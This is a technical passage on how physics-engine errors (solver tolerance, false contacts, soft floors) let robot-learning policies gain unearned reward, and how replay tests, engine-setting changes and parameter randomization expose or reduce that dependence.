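More iterations can also add an error. By default this solver applies gravity once, at the start of the full step, but applies the force of a joint's motor in portions, one per substep. NVIDIA shows that a joint holding a weight can then never settle at zero velocity if there is more than one position iteration. For a soft motor, NVIDIA's simplified version of the loop gives a reported resting velocity of

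g · h · (n − 1) / (2n)

where n is the number of position iterations. At 120 steps per second that is zero for n = 1 and about 3 centimetres per second for n = 4, and it approaches 4 as n grows. The joint isn't going anywhere, but a policy that observes joint velocities would read this as motion. The remedy is a setting that applies gravity and other outside forces in every substep.

### Exact answers to the engine's own equations

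Even a fully converged solver does not remove model error, such as the softened contacts that let a held pen creep. MuJoCo does not allow the softening term to be zero, so contacts are never perfectly hard, no matter how many iterations the solver runs.

MuJoCo's developers defend this softness. They argue that perfectly hard contact is also an approximation, because real materials deform, and that designers often make a robot's contact surfaces soft on purpose. Softness need not give a policy anything to exploit. A contact that returns no more energy than it absorbed provides no free motion, although a policy may still gain from odd behavior when a grip slowly slips. Softening also makes the equations easier to solve. The developers report that ten passes of projected Gauss–Seidel give practically the exact solution for typical robot models, so for many robots in MuJoCo there is little solver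 error left to remove.

PhysX uses a simplified friction model. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, the engine groups nearby contact points into a patch, picks at most two as anchors, and divides the total normal force equally between them. A real sole pressed down mainly at the heel has most of its friction there, but in PhysX the two anchors share the friction evenly, however many iterations the solver runs. According to Isaac Lab, tasks tuned on PhysX can feel "grippier" than in MJWarp at the same friction coefficient. More iterations will not make the two engines agree, because they solve different equations.

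If a grasped object creeps, raising the iteration cap is an easy way to find out why. Creep that persists after the solver has converged comes from the contact model, so the user has to change the model. Isaac Lab's *MJWarp Solver* describes a setting that makes friction harder relative to the normal force. Genesis has an optional extra pass against slipping, but it is off by default and its developers still call it experimental.

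Convergence also doesn't correct wrong inputs. When PhysX runs on a graphics processor, it reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts, and if that runs out, it may crash or silently drop some of them. The solver can then converge perfectly on the remaining contacts while a hand passes through an object. If collision detection reports a false overlap, a more thorough solve may enforce the false correction more fully, and in one PhysX test, more iterations did make the ejected objects fly out faster.

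### A peg that went through the wall

*Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether stricter contact handling changes what a policy learns. The Midas simulator never lets bodies intersect. It adds an energy that rises steeply as two surfaces approach, and it checks the whole path of every proposed movement for collisions before accepting it.

They trained a policy to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 millimetres into a container with an inner radius of 40 millimetres. The policy observed the cylinder's position and set the gripper's velocity in three directions. It earned reward for moving down inside the container and a bonus for reaching the target depth, with a larger bonus for arriving sooner. They then repeated the training in Bullet with the same task settings.

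After about 20 training iterations, the policy in Midas succeeded in over 90 percent of attempts and the one in Bullet in around 75 percent. Chen and colleagues tested each policy 200 times after 30 iterations and plotted the cylinder's final position in every successful insertion. The gap is 5 millimetres, so an inserted cylinder has to be within 5 millimetres of the center. All the cylinders in Midas were within that limit, but 95 percent of those in Bullet were outside it, which means they were partly inside the container's wall.

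So nearly all of the successes in Bullet were impossible insertions. The policy could collect the bonus without learning to center the peg, which is the hard part of the task. This comes close to showing that the policy depends on a simulator artifact. Running the policy from Bullet in Midas and measuring how much of its score remained would settle the question.

Chen and colleagues also widened the cylinder to 39 millimetres, leaving a gap of 1 millimetre. The policy trained in Midas still succeeded in 85 percent of 100 tests, while the one trained in Bullet succeeded in 2 percent. This result is weaker evidence about contact accuracy because Bullet keeps a 1-millimetre collision margin around shapes, which Chen and colleagues could not adjust. In a separate test in Bullet, a 9-millimetre beam had already failed to fit into a 10-millimetre notch. The margin may have closed the gap around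 the cylinder too, in which case no policy could have done well.

The margin should keep bodies further apart, so it doesn't explain the overlaps in the easier task. The comparison supports the claim that a policy can learn to use overlap when the engine allows it. But Midas and Bullet differ in their contact rules, collision detection and motor models as well as their solvers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the overlap more iterations in Bullet would have removed.

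### A bicycle robot and its speed limits

The engine adds some artificial forces on purpose. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator built on PhysX. The robot then rode a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail in Zurich at an average of 3.26 metres per second.

They noticed that the engine enforced velocity limits on the robot's joints by adding artificial external forces. A motor inside a robot pushes two of the robot's parts in opposite directions, so it can't change the momentum of the whole robot in midair, but an external force can. A policy that drove a joint to its limit during a jump might in principle use that force to steer its flight or soften its landing.

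To keep the policy from exploiting these forces, Jenelten and colleagues turned the limits off in the engine and ended a training episode whenever a joint exceeded its permitted speed. This still discouraged the policy from exceeding the limit, but the engine no longer applied a force when a joint reached it. A better-converged solve would not have removed the force, because the force is part of the problem being solved. MuJoCo has no equivalent of these limits, and Newton ignores them when it passes a robot to MuJoCo's solver, so running the policy with that solver would be one way to check whether it depends on them.

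They also ran the physics at 500 updates per second, where earlier work on the same robot had used 200. The policy acts 50 times per second, so each command now spans ten updates instead of four. They modeled the tires as exact ring shapes instead of meshed cylinders, which made tight turns more stable but slowed the simulation by about 20 percent. The appendix that describes the velocity limits is good evidence that experienced engineers take the hazard seriously, but it gives no figures for how much a policy gained from the artificial forces.

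None of these experiments varies only the tolerance during training. Chen and colleagues changed the whole engine, and Jenelten and colleagues used one that has no global tolerance to vary. Macklin and colleagues trained policies with their accurate solver, including one for a humanoid that turned quickly by using the moment when its feet began to slip, but they did so to demonstrate robustness, not to compare tolerances. A controlled study would train the same policy several times in one engine at a loose and a tight tolerance, with the iteration cap high enough that no run reached it, and then score every policy at the tight tolerance. If the policies trained at the loose tolerance lost much more of their score than the others, solver error would be the likely cause.

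## Rerunning behavior with one engine setting changed

Training the same policy several times under different settings takes a lot of compute. Rerunning existing behavior with one engine setting changed is a test that needs less. In an open-loop replay, the engine receives the recorded motor commands regardless of what happens in the scene. In a closed-loop rerun, the policy chooses new actions, so it can respond to the change.

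Because a replay keeps the commands the same and changes only the physics, it can show whether an artifact decided the outcome of a particular episode, but not how well the policy would perform without the artifact. Suppose a walker relies slightly on a floor that returns too much energy. If an experimenter removes the extra energy and replays the commands, the robot will probably fall, because the commands no longer fit its motion. Had the policy been choosing the commands, it might have adjusted the next step and kept the robot walking. Measuring the relative loss therefore requires closed-loop reruns. However, many policies choose actions partly at random, so the outcome of these reruns can change even if the engine doesn't.

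### Replaying an episode exactly

In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University presented SimuGuard, a tool for both kinds of test, in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. They used it to audit five benchmarks of simulated robot manipulation. Most of their evidence comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with a time step of 4 milliseconds. In its Place Can Basket task, the robot puts a can into a basket. In some episodes, the can suddenly shot out of the basket while no part of the robot was touching it. The benchmark counted most of these episodes as policy failures.

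SimuGuard records the motor commands at every time step. For a replay, it rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the commands from the beginning. Replays that start in the middle drift by millimetres to centimetres, because PhysX can't exactly restore a saved state in which bodies touch. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, a replay must also include the forces from which the solver starts each step, because LIBERO's own code alters them. None of 33 replays matched the original when SimuGuard left these values out, while all 400 matched to the last bit when it included them.

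This precision lets the researchers change an engine setting 0.1 seconds before an artifact and keep everything up to that moment identical. When they applied changes from the first time step instead, every setting they tried also turned failures without any artifact into successes. An early change alters how the robot grips the can, and after that the rerun has little in common with the original episode.

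To find artifacts, SimuGuard looks for objects that start moving too fast at a contact. It first selects any object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one time step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

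Two more stages discard events that have ordinary causes. A falling object can also be fast, so SimuGuard keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed gravity would give it over the height Δz that it dropped. For a 10-centimetre drop, the threshold is 2.1 metres per second. The last stage deals with motion that the robot passes on, for example by shoving a basket with bread in it. It discards the event unless the bread moves at least 1.5 times as fast as the basket did.

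Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from Place Can Basket physically implausible. They judged none of the 20 difficult clips without a confirmed event implausible. The detector did much worse on two other benchmarks, where only 26 percent of the checked flags on RoboLab and 30 percent on RoboDojo were real artifacts. On those benchmarks, the detector is a way to choose episodes for a person to watch.

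### A threshold that rejects good triangles

The researchers ran the LingBot-VA policy on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. Its artifacts clustered in five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of its 44 failures in those tasks contained an artifact. On Place Can Basket, PhysX typically reported that the can had sunk 21.5 millimetres into the basket, although the can had moved less than 1 millimetre in that time step. In the episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces that PhysX treated as overlapping were actually separate, typically by 15 millimetres.

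PhysX represents objects like these as sets of small convex pieces and uses an algorithm called GJK to compute the distance between two pieces. GJK approaches the closest points step by step, using triangles that it builds from the pieces' corners. A triangle that is almost a straight line causes numerical trouble, so PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, replaces a triangle with a line segment if

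|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its edges in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres already fails, although its shape is perfectly good. GJK then stops early and returns points that aren't the closest. From these the engine can pick the wrong face of the thin wall, and it reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

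PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects that kind of triangle only when its sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre. To confirm the cause, the researchers fed recorded positions into PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. With the old threshold, the code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the new threshold, it produced none of them and left the depth of four real contacts unchanged.

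### Why stricter settings threw the can harder

The researchers also tested how engines respond to a deep overlap, whatever its cause. They placed the can at rest in 300 positions inside the basket, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres, and ran the engine without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Poses in which the can was thrown | Exit speed |
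|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
| PhysX, 32 position and 8 velocity iterations (RoboTwin: 10 and 1) | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

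More solver iterations barely changed how often PhysX threw the can and almost doubled its speed. If an engine removes an overlap in one time step, the exit speed is roughly

exit speed ≈ penetration / h

Dividing 20 millimetres by a step of 4 milliseconds gives a speed of 5 metres per second. A step of 1 millisecond gives 20 metres per second and 16 times the kinetic energy, so a shorter step makes this artifact worse.

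In an ordinary collision, a foot moving at speed v sinks at most vh between two checks, so penetration / h never exceeds v, however short the step. The danger comes from overlaps whose depth doesn't depend on h, such as a false report from collision detection or an object that starts the simulation inside another. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* describes the second case under the heading "Overlapping objects explode" and warns that the same thing can happen when a user drastically reduces the time step of a running simulation.

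The formula is only a rough guide. With RoboTwin's settings, the can left about one and a half times as fast as the formula predicts, and with the higher iteration counts almost three times as fast. Shallow overlaps produced much lower speeds than predicted. When the researchers pushed the can 10 millimetres into the basket floor, it left at 0.04 metres per second, compared with 4.20 metres per second from 20 millimetres. They didn't vary the time step, so the figure of 20 metres per second is calculated rather than measured.

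MuJoCo spreads the correction over its contact time constant, so shortening h alone doesn't produce this growth, but making the contact harder does. At the 8-millisecond setting in the table, the hardest contact MuJoCo normally allows with a 4-millisecond step, the simulator threw the can eight times as often as at the default.

### Capping the separation speed

The separation-speed cap is the maximum speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. With a cap of 1 metre per second, PhysX needs about 20 milliseconds, or five time steps, to clear a 20-millimetre overlap.

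The researchers replayed the 21 failed Place Can Basket episodes in which LingBot-VA had encountered an artifact, changing one setting just before the artifact occurred. The benchmark's success check was passed in 18 episodes with the cap at 1 metre per second, 14 with a can ten times heavier, and 12 with more solver iterations. The can's typical top speed after the change was 1.39 metres per second with the cap, 3.72 with the heavier can, and 11.20 with more iterations.

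With more iterations, over half of the failed episodes succeeded even though the can still flew about. A tiny difference in the can's position can prevent the false contact or drop the can back into the basket. In a separate test, the researchers left the physics unchanged and let the policy take over one second before the artifact, and 10 of the 21 episodes succeeded. Anyone who reruns a policy in a modified engine therefore needs matching reruns in the original engine to distinguish the effect of the modification from chance.

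In the replays with 18 rescues, the cap applied to every body until the end of the episode. When the researchers applied it only to the thrown can, and only for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, there were 14 rescues, so some of the original 18 came from later contacts. The short cap also turned 8 of the 16 successful episodes with an artifact into failures. In those episodes the can had probably bounced around and landed in the basket anyway. The short cap changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artifact, which covered several tasks.

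Leaving the cap on permanently raised LingBot-VA's successes at Place Can Basket from 67 to 81 of 90 attempts, but cut its success rate at Place Object Basket from 90 to 50 percent. A second policy, HyVLA, fell from 95 percent to about 50 percent on Place Object Basket. The researchers don't identify the mechanism, but the cap may also slow corrections of real overlaps, leaving objects sunk into the gripper or the basket for longer. According to the manual page *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* for the Unity game engine, a cap that is too low may leave bodies overlapping.

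A cap on the speed at which overlapping bodies separate also limits the free energy they gain, but doesn't eliminate it. A body that leaves an overlap at 1 metre per second can rise 5 centimetres, and a jumping robot could use that at every landing. At 0.1 metres per second, the body can rise half a millimetre.

### Repairing the faulty rule

The alternative is to correct the rule that produces the false overlap. The researchers changed the one threshold in a copy of RoboTwin's engine and reran LingBot-VA on the five container tasks. It succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. The change made almost no difference on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 in the original engine.

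Testing the repair required closed-loop runs because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts while the robot is gripping the can. Replays of recorded commands therefore drifted from the original episodes long before the artifact occurred. Open-loop replay works best for a change that can be switched on just before the artifact.

Repairing a known fault is better than generally stricter settings or a permanent cap, because it removes the false information and leaves correct contacts largely unchanged. But each repair covers only one fault. When the researchers dropped a heavy cube onto a light one in PhysX, the cubes really did overlap, by 32 millimetres, and the light one flew off at 63 metres per second with either threshold. In RoboDojo, where PhysX runs on a graphics processor, they found similar false contacts in different code, which the repair doesn't change. A moderate cap is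 still useful against undiscovered faults if the user checks its effect on the task.

### Policies that suffered from the artifact

These results don't show that a policy learned to exploit the engine. LingBot-VA learned by imitating recorded robot behavior, according to *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026). *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports that HyVLA's results on RoboTwin come from supervised fine-tuning and that its reinforcement learning took place on real robots. Ejections also occurred with RoboTwin's own scripted controller, which doesn't learn. It failed on 22 starting scenes of Place Can Basket. Sixteen of those attempts contained an ejection, and 13 of the 16 passed when rerun with the cap.

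The SimuGuard experiments show which settings stop an ejection, but not how much a reward-trained policy would lose without the ejection. Some successful episodes failed under the short cap, which suggests that such a policy could benefit from learning to release the can where the engine tends to throw it back into the basket. Other artifacts would be much easier to exploit. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, Pham (2026) simulated a suitcase that a robot was supposed to close. Inconsistent joint parameters made the lid snap shut at the start, so a policy trained on that suitcase could earn its reward by doing nothing.

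### A gait that needed a soft floor

There is older evidence from a policy that did learn by reward. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk under several contact models. Their soft model treats the floor as a damped spring:

f_n = k_p · p − k_d · min(v_n, 0)

Here p is the penetration and v_n is the speed at which the foot and floor separate, so the damping acts only while the foot is sinking. The stiffness k_p was 12,000 and the damping k_d was 3. If these values are in standard units and a 12-kilogram robot lands on all four feet, the damping absorbs only 2 or 3 percent of the impact energy, and the floor returns the rest.

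Schwarke and colleagues compared a soft floor with a hard contact model, which computes the forces needed to prevent overlap, and with a smoothed version of the hard model, in which the contact force rises along an S-shaped curve instead of switching on at once. The soft floor produced the highest reward and the deepest average penetration, and the robot learned to bounce on it as if on a trampoline. When a policy trained on the soft floor was run under hard contact, the robot lost its balance and fell after a few time steps. Policies trained with smoothed contact kept walking under hard contact.

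This comes close to the definition of an artifact-dependent policy. The smoothed-contact policies serve as a control, showing that switching to hard contact doesn't by itself make a robot fall. But hard contact also changes friction and the timing of each footfall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the returned energy. The training method may matter too, because it followed gradients computed through the simulator and could therefore find the floor's springiness faster than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

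In *DiffSim2Real*, Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues (2024) later got policies trained with smoothed contact to walk on a real robot. They report that the soft-contact gaits did not transfer to hardware.

Schwarke and colleagues couldn't train on a much stiffer spring because the gradients diverged. Rerunning a frozen policy needs no gradients, so an experimenter could gradually stiffen the floor, using a time step short enough for each stiffness, and find the stiffness at which the gait fails.

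### Finding the setting that matters

The same idea works for any policy whose score looks too good. The experimenter reruns the frozen policy while making the engine stricter in stages:

1. Halve the time step h until the score stops changing. Keep the control interval and the contact's softness fixed. A drop here points to integration error or to contacts that the engine detects late.
2. At the smallest step, raise the iteration cap and tighten the tolerance until the solver converges. A drop at this stage points to an unconverged solve or, with PhysX's Temporal Gauss–Seidel solver, possibly to the shorter substeps.
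3. Keep both refinements and change the contact model, for example by making the contact harder, correcting a collision shape or capping the separation speed. A drop here points to model error.

Suppose a walker covers 100 metres under the original settings, 97 with a shorter time step, 96 with a converged solver and 20 on a harder floor. Its gait probably depends on the floor being soft, and training it with more solver iterations would not help. The time step is tested first because shortening it sometimes removes what looks like a model error.

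More violent motion after a setting change is as informative as a drop in the score. If objects fly out faster when the timestep h shrinks, the experimenter should look for overlaps that don't come from motion and check the collision detection before reducing h further. If the score drops, replaying recorded episodes and switching the change on just before a suspicious event can show whether that event caused the drop.

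Training a second policy under the stricter setting and running it in both versions of the engine helps show whether the original behavior depends on an artifact or is just easily disrupted by small changes. The smoothed-contact policies served this purpose for Schwarke and colleagues. Success counts also vary when the settings stay the same. LingBot-VA succeeded on Place Can Basket 23, 24 and 20 times in three rounds of 30. An experimenter needs roughly 100 runs at each setting to tell a drop from 90 to 80 percent apart from this variation.

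## How randomizing friction, mass and stiffness works against exploitation

Parameter randomization leaves a physics engine's errors in place but is meant to reduce the reward for exploiting them. A trick that works in only some versions of the simulator gets less reward on average, so training may replace it with behavior that works in all of them.

### The objective and the training loop

Let ξ be the list of physical parameters and θ the adjustable numbers in the policy. J(θ, ξ) is the return, the total reward that the policy can expect from an episode in the simulator with parameters ξ. Ordinary training maximizes the return for a single ξ. With randomization, ξ comes from a probability distribution, and training maximizes the average

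J(θ) = E_ξ[ J(θ, ξ) ]

This is the general form that Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) give in their review of the field, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. The usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose which parameters to vary and a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every parameter and load the values into the engine.
3. Run the whole episode with those values, usually without showing them to the policy.
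4. Update the policy on a batch of such episodes, then repeat with new draws.

The first step is mostly a matter of judgment. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few parameters that matter for the task. Some parameters don't. The mass of an idealized rolling ball, for instance, has no effect on its motion. An example in the *Domain Randomization* guide for mjlab, a robot-learning framework that runs on MuJoCo, draws foot friction between 0.3 and 1.2. *TopoRetarget* (2026), which trains robot hands to manipulate objects, multiplies object masses by 0.4 to 1.6 and joint friction by 0.5 to 2.

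Randomizing over a wide range can create new artifacts. According to the review, low masses quickly make the equations stiff. In the time-step example, the 1-kilogram foot on a springy floor was stable at h = 5 milliseconds. With the same floor and time step, semi-implicit Euler would be unstable for any mass drawn below 0.125 kilograms.

Many projects draw some physics values only once, before training begins, so each parallel copy of the simulator keeps its values throughout training. *TopoRetarget* does this for mass and friction, and *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) does it for friction and bounciness. The reasons are partly technical. Isaac Lab sets masses on the CPU and recommends doing so only at initialization. It also draws friction values only once, because PhysX crashes if a scene has more than 64,000 distinct surface materials.

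### Why a draw lasts for the whole episode

Redrawing the parameters at every time step often gives the policy more to rely on than drawing them once per episode, because the variation averages out. Suppose friction is drawn from a uniform distribution between 0.4 and 1.3. At h = 2 milliseconds, one second of sliding contains 500 draws, and their average almost always lies between 0.82 and 0.88. The policy is then effectively training in a single simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.85 and some jitter. A trick that needs an average friction of at least 0.8 would work virtually every time, whereas with one draw per episode it would fail in almost half of the episodes.

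Redrawing parameters at every step can also cause motion by itself. Muratore and colleagues give the example in their review of a stack of cubes whose sizes change while their positions stay fixed. The cubes either lose contact or overlap, and the engine pushes overlapping cubes apart. Changing the sizes once, before the episode starts, is harmless if the cubes are repositioned to fit. The reviewers add that drawing parameters once per episode is the most common approach but has no rigorous theoretical justification. Random pushes are an exception to per-episode drawing, since they represent disturbances that do change from moment to moment.

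### When a trick stops paying

Suppose a trick earns 100 points in draws where the artifact works and 10 elsewhere, because the robot falls over. Honest behavior earns 60 everywhere. If the artifact works in a fraction p of the draws, the trick has the higher average when

100p + 10(1 − p) > 60

which means p > 5/9. Randomization therefore removes the trick only if it spoils the artifact in at least four draws out of nine.

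The two-block example shows how this can happen. After one solver pass, the force pressing the blocks together is 5 newtons instead of the correct 10, so a sideways push of 4 newtons moves the upper block if the friction coefficient is below 0.8. With the correct force, the block would move only if the coefficient were below 0.4. If the coefficient is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 1.3, the artifact works in 4/9 of draws, and a policy with the payoffs above would stop using the trick. If the range is 0.4 to 1.0, the artifact works in two thirds of draws, and the policy would keep using it.

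But the policy can also adapt the exploit. With a push of 7 newtons, the block slides in every draw from 0.4 to 1.3, whereas with correct forces it would slide only below 0.7. If the motors are strong enough, the policy may learn this harder push. Randomization has then removed one version of the exploit and selected another that works over a wider range.

The size of the reward also matters. If the trick earned 1,000 points when it worked, it would need to work in only about 5 percent of the draws. Free energy can produce rewards of that size, so a few unstable simulators at the edge of a mass range could dominate the average. Limiting the reward per episode, or ending episodes in which something moves impossibly fast, would reduce this risk.

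These thresholds assume that the policy commits to one behavior. A policy with memory could try the trick early in each episode and switch to the intended behavior if the trick failed. If the attempt lowered the score by 5 points, this strategy would average 95p + 55(1 − p), which is more than the 60 from the intended behavior alone whenever the trick works in more than one eighth of the draws.

### Artifacts that every draw shares

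If the artifact works in every draw, p is 1 and the trick always wins. Drawing more simulators or widening the ranges helps only if some of the new draws stop the artifact from working.

Explicit Euler adds energy to an oscillator at each step in proportion to the stiffness divided by the mass. For the 5 Hz oscillator at h = 10 milliseconds, halving the mass raises the gain from about 10 to 20 percent per step and doubling the mass lowers it to 5 percent, but no mass or stiffness makes it zero. A swimmer that twitches to collect this energy would therefore gain some in every random draw of the parameters.

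Something similar happened in robot grasping. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced OmniReset, a training method that starts episodes from many different arrangements of robot and object. According to *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which builds on this method, OmniReset gave the gripper's rubber pads a friction coefficient of 100. A pad that presses with 1 newton can then hold up to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. Any grasp that squeezed the object at all held it in place, even a physically implausible one.

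The training setup randomized the objects' masses, but no ordinary change in mass can break such a grip. Randomizing the objects' friction would not have helped either, because the engine was set to use the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients. The pads' coefficient was 100, so the engine would have used 100 whether the object's coefficient was 0.3 or 1.2.

Lowering the pads' friction removed the implausible grasps but made learning harder, because the unrealistic friction had been helping the policy find its first successes. *A Balanced Data Diet* compared fixed friction values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a task where the robot inserts a rod into a hole. Only the policy with a value of 2 trained stably, so the project used 2 for everything.

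### The Khepera experiment

The idea that a policy can depend on whatever stays the same across episodes predates deep learning. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey asked how much random noise a simulator should contain. They fitted a simulator to measurements of a real Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with eight sensors for nearby obstacles and light, and evolved small neural networks to control the robot.

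One task was to drive fast and straight around a 50-centimetre arena with four cylinders in it. The other was to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. Each task had three levels of noise on the sensors and motors: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and double that amount. Each combination of task and noise level had five evolutionary runs, for 30 in total. Each run had 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each.

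They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot. They scored each network out of 10 for the quality of its behavior in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behavior matched that simulated behavior.

| Task | Noise | Quality in simulation, runs 1–5 | Average | Match with reality, runs 1–5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 5, 3, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
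| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 8, 5, 4, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4, 8, 4, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 5, 8, 9, 7, 5 | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level gave the highest average scores in both tasks. But the experimenters judged the scores themselves, each average covers only five runs, and the individual scores overlap a lot. Two of the failures are more informative than the averages, because Jakobi and colleagues worked out what caused them.

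In a simulation without noise, one network drove a robot around the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The simulated robot responded identically every time, so it could repeat the loop forever. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, and it drifted into objects on a side where the network couldn't detect them.

The failure at double noise was a light-seeker that scored 7 in simulation and 2 for its match with reality. It had one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to switch on their wheels. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, which moved the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, advanced very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

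This controller evolved to depend on the noise because, although individual readings were unpredictable, every trial had the same excessive level of noise. Redrawing friction at every step has the same weakness.

### Varying the accidents of the simulation

Two years later, Jakobi (1997) turned this lesson into a theory in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. He divided a simulation into two parts. The base set contains the features the controller is meant to use, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. The implementation aspects are everything else, which has no basis in reality but which the programmer has to fill in to make the simulation run.

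Jakobi's method varies the base set from trial to trial just enough to cover the likely modeling errors, so that the controller learns to tolerate them. It varies the implementation aspects much more, so that a controller that relies on them can't reliably score well. Noise levels should also change between trials.

Jakobi tested this with deliberately crude simulators. In one task, a Khepera robot had to remember which side of a corridor a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulator represented the junction by moving the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a solid wall behind it where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that part of the wall as an implementation aspect, setting them to maximum in some trials and to low or completely random values in others. He also randomized several dimensions,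 including the corridor width, which ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres. On the real robot, the evolved controller turned the correct way in all 60 trials.

The second task used a camera robot that had to approach a white triangle and avoid a square under flickering lamps. Jakobi varied the pixel values, the camera's alignment and the robot's momentum. The real robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Neither experiment tested a controller evolved without the variation, so the results show that the whole method can work but not how much the variation contributed. The variation also made learning harder. Controllers using an older type of network never became reliable in the second simulator, and Jakobi had to replace that network type.

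In Jakobi's terms, friction, mass and stiffness usually belong to the base set, because a walking robot ought to use friction. Energy that the simulator wrongly creates at a contact is an implementation aspect. Randomizing the physical parameters varies that energy only as a side effect, and sometimes too little to matter. Following Jakobi's theory would mean varying the source of that energy directly, for instance by changing the contact model or the time step.

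Jakobi's guarantee holds only if the different versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common. He conceded that this is hard to ensure, but argued that with enough variation, it would be much easier to evolve controllers that ignore an aspect than ones that exploit what its versions share. With the gripper pads, however, the shared feature was easy to find because closing the gripper almost anywhere on the object was enough.

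### Overfitting to a finite set of simulators

So far p has been the fraction of all possible draws in which a trick works. Training uses a finite number of draws, and the trick may work in a larger fraction of those by luck. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error the simulation optimization bias.

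For n sampled simulators, the average return of a policy is

Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) · Σ J(θ, ξ_i)

and the bias is

b_n = E[ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ)

The first term is the best score any policy can achieve on a sample, averaged over all the samples one might draw. The second is the best average return any policy can achieve over the full distribution.

The bias is never negative. Let θ* be the policy with the best true average. On any sample, the policy that is best for that sample scores at least as well as θ*, so

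max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ≥ Ĵ_n(θ*)

Averaged over all samples, the right side becomes J(θ*), the true maximum. The left side becomes the first term of the bias, so the difference can't be negative.

To see why the bias shrinks, take n + 1 simulators and leave out each one in turn. This gives n + 1 groups of n simulators. The average return over all the simulators equals the average over the groups. If each group could have its own best policy, the result would be at least as good as with one policy for all of them. Each group is also a random sample of size n, so

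E[ max_θ Ĵ_{n+1}(θ) ] ≤ E[ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ]

The true maximum doesn't change, so b_{n+1} is at most b_n. This proves only that the bias never grows, but the bias does go to zero when there are few policies to choose from.

Suppose the artifact works in half of the parameter draws. The trick's true average is then 55, which is worse than the 60 from honest behavior.

| Simulators in the sample | Expected score of the best policy on its own sample | Bias | Chance that the trick looks better |
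|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 63.7 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 100 | 60.3 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | Almost 0 | 0.02% |

With 100 simulators the bias is already tiny, but the trick would still win in about one training run out of seven. A project that draws its parameters only once therefore needs many parallel simulators. Drawing new values for every episode instead enlarges the sample as training continues.

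### Deciding when to stop

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require the best policy for the full distribution. Muratore, Gienger and Peters estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap of a candidate policy θ_c:

G(θ_c) = max_θ J(θ) − J(θ_c)

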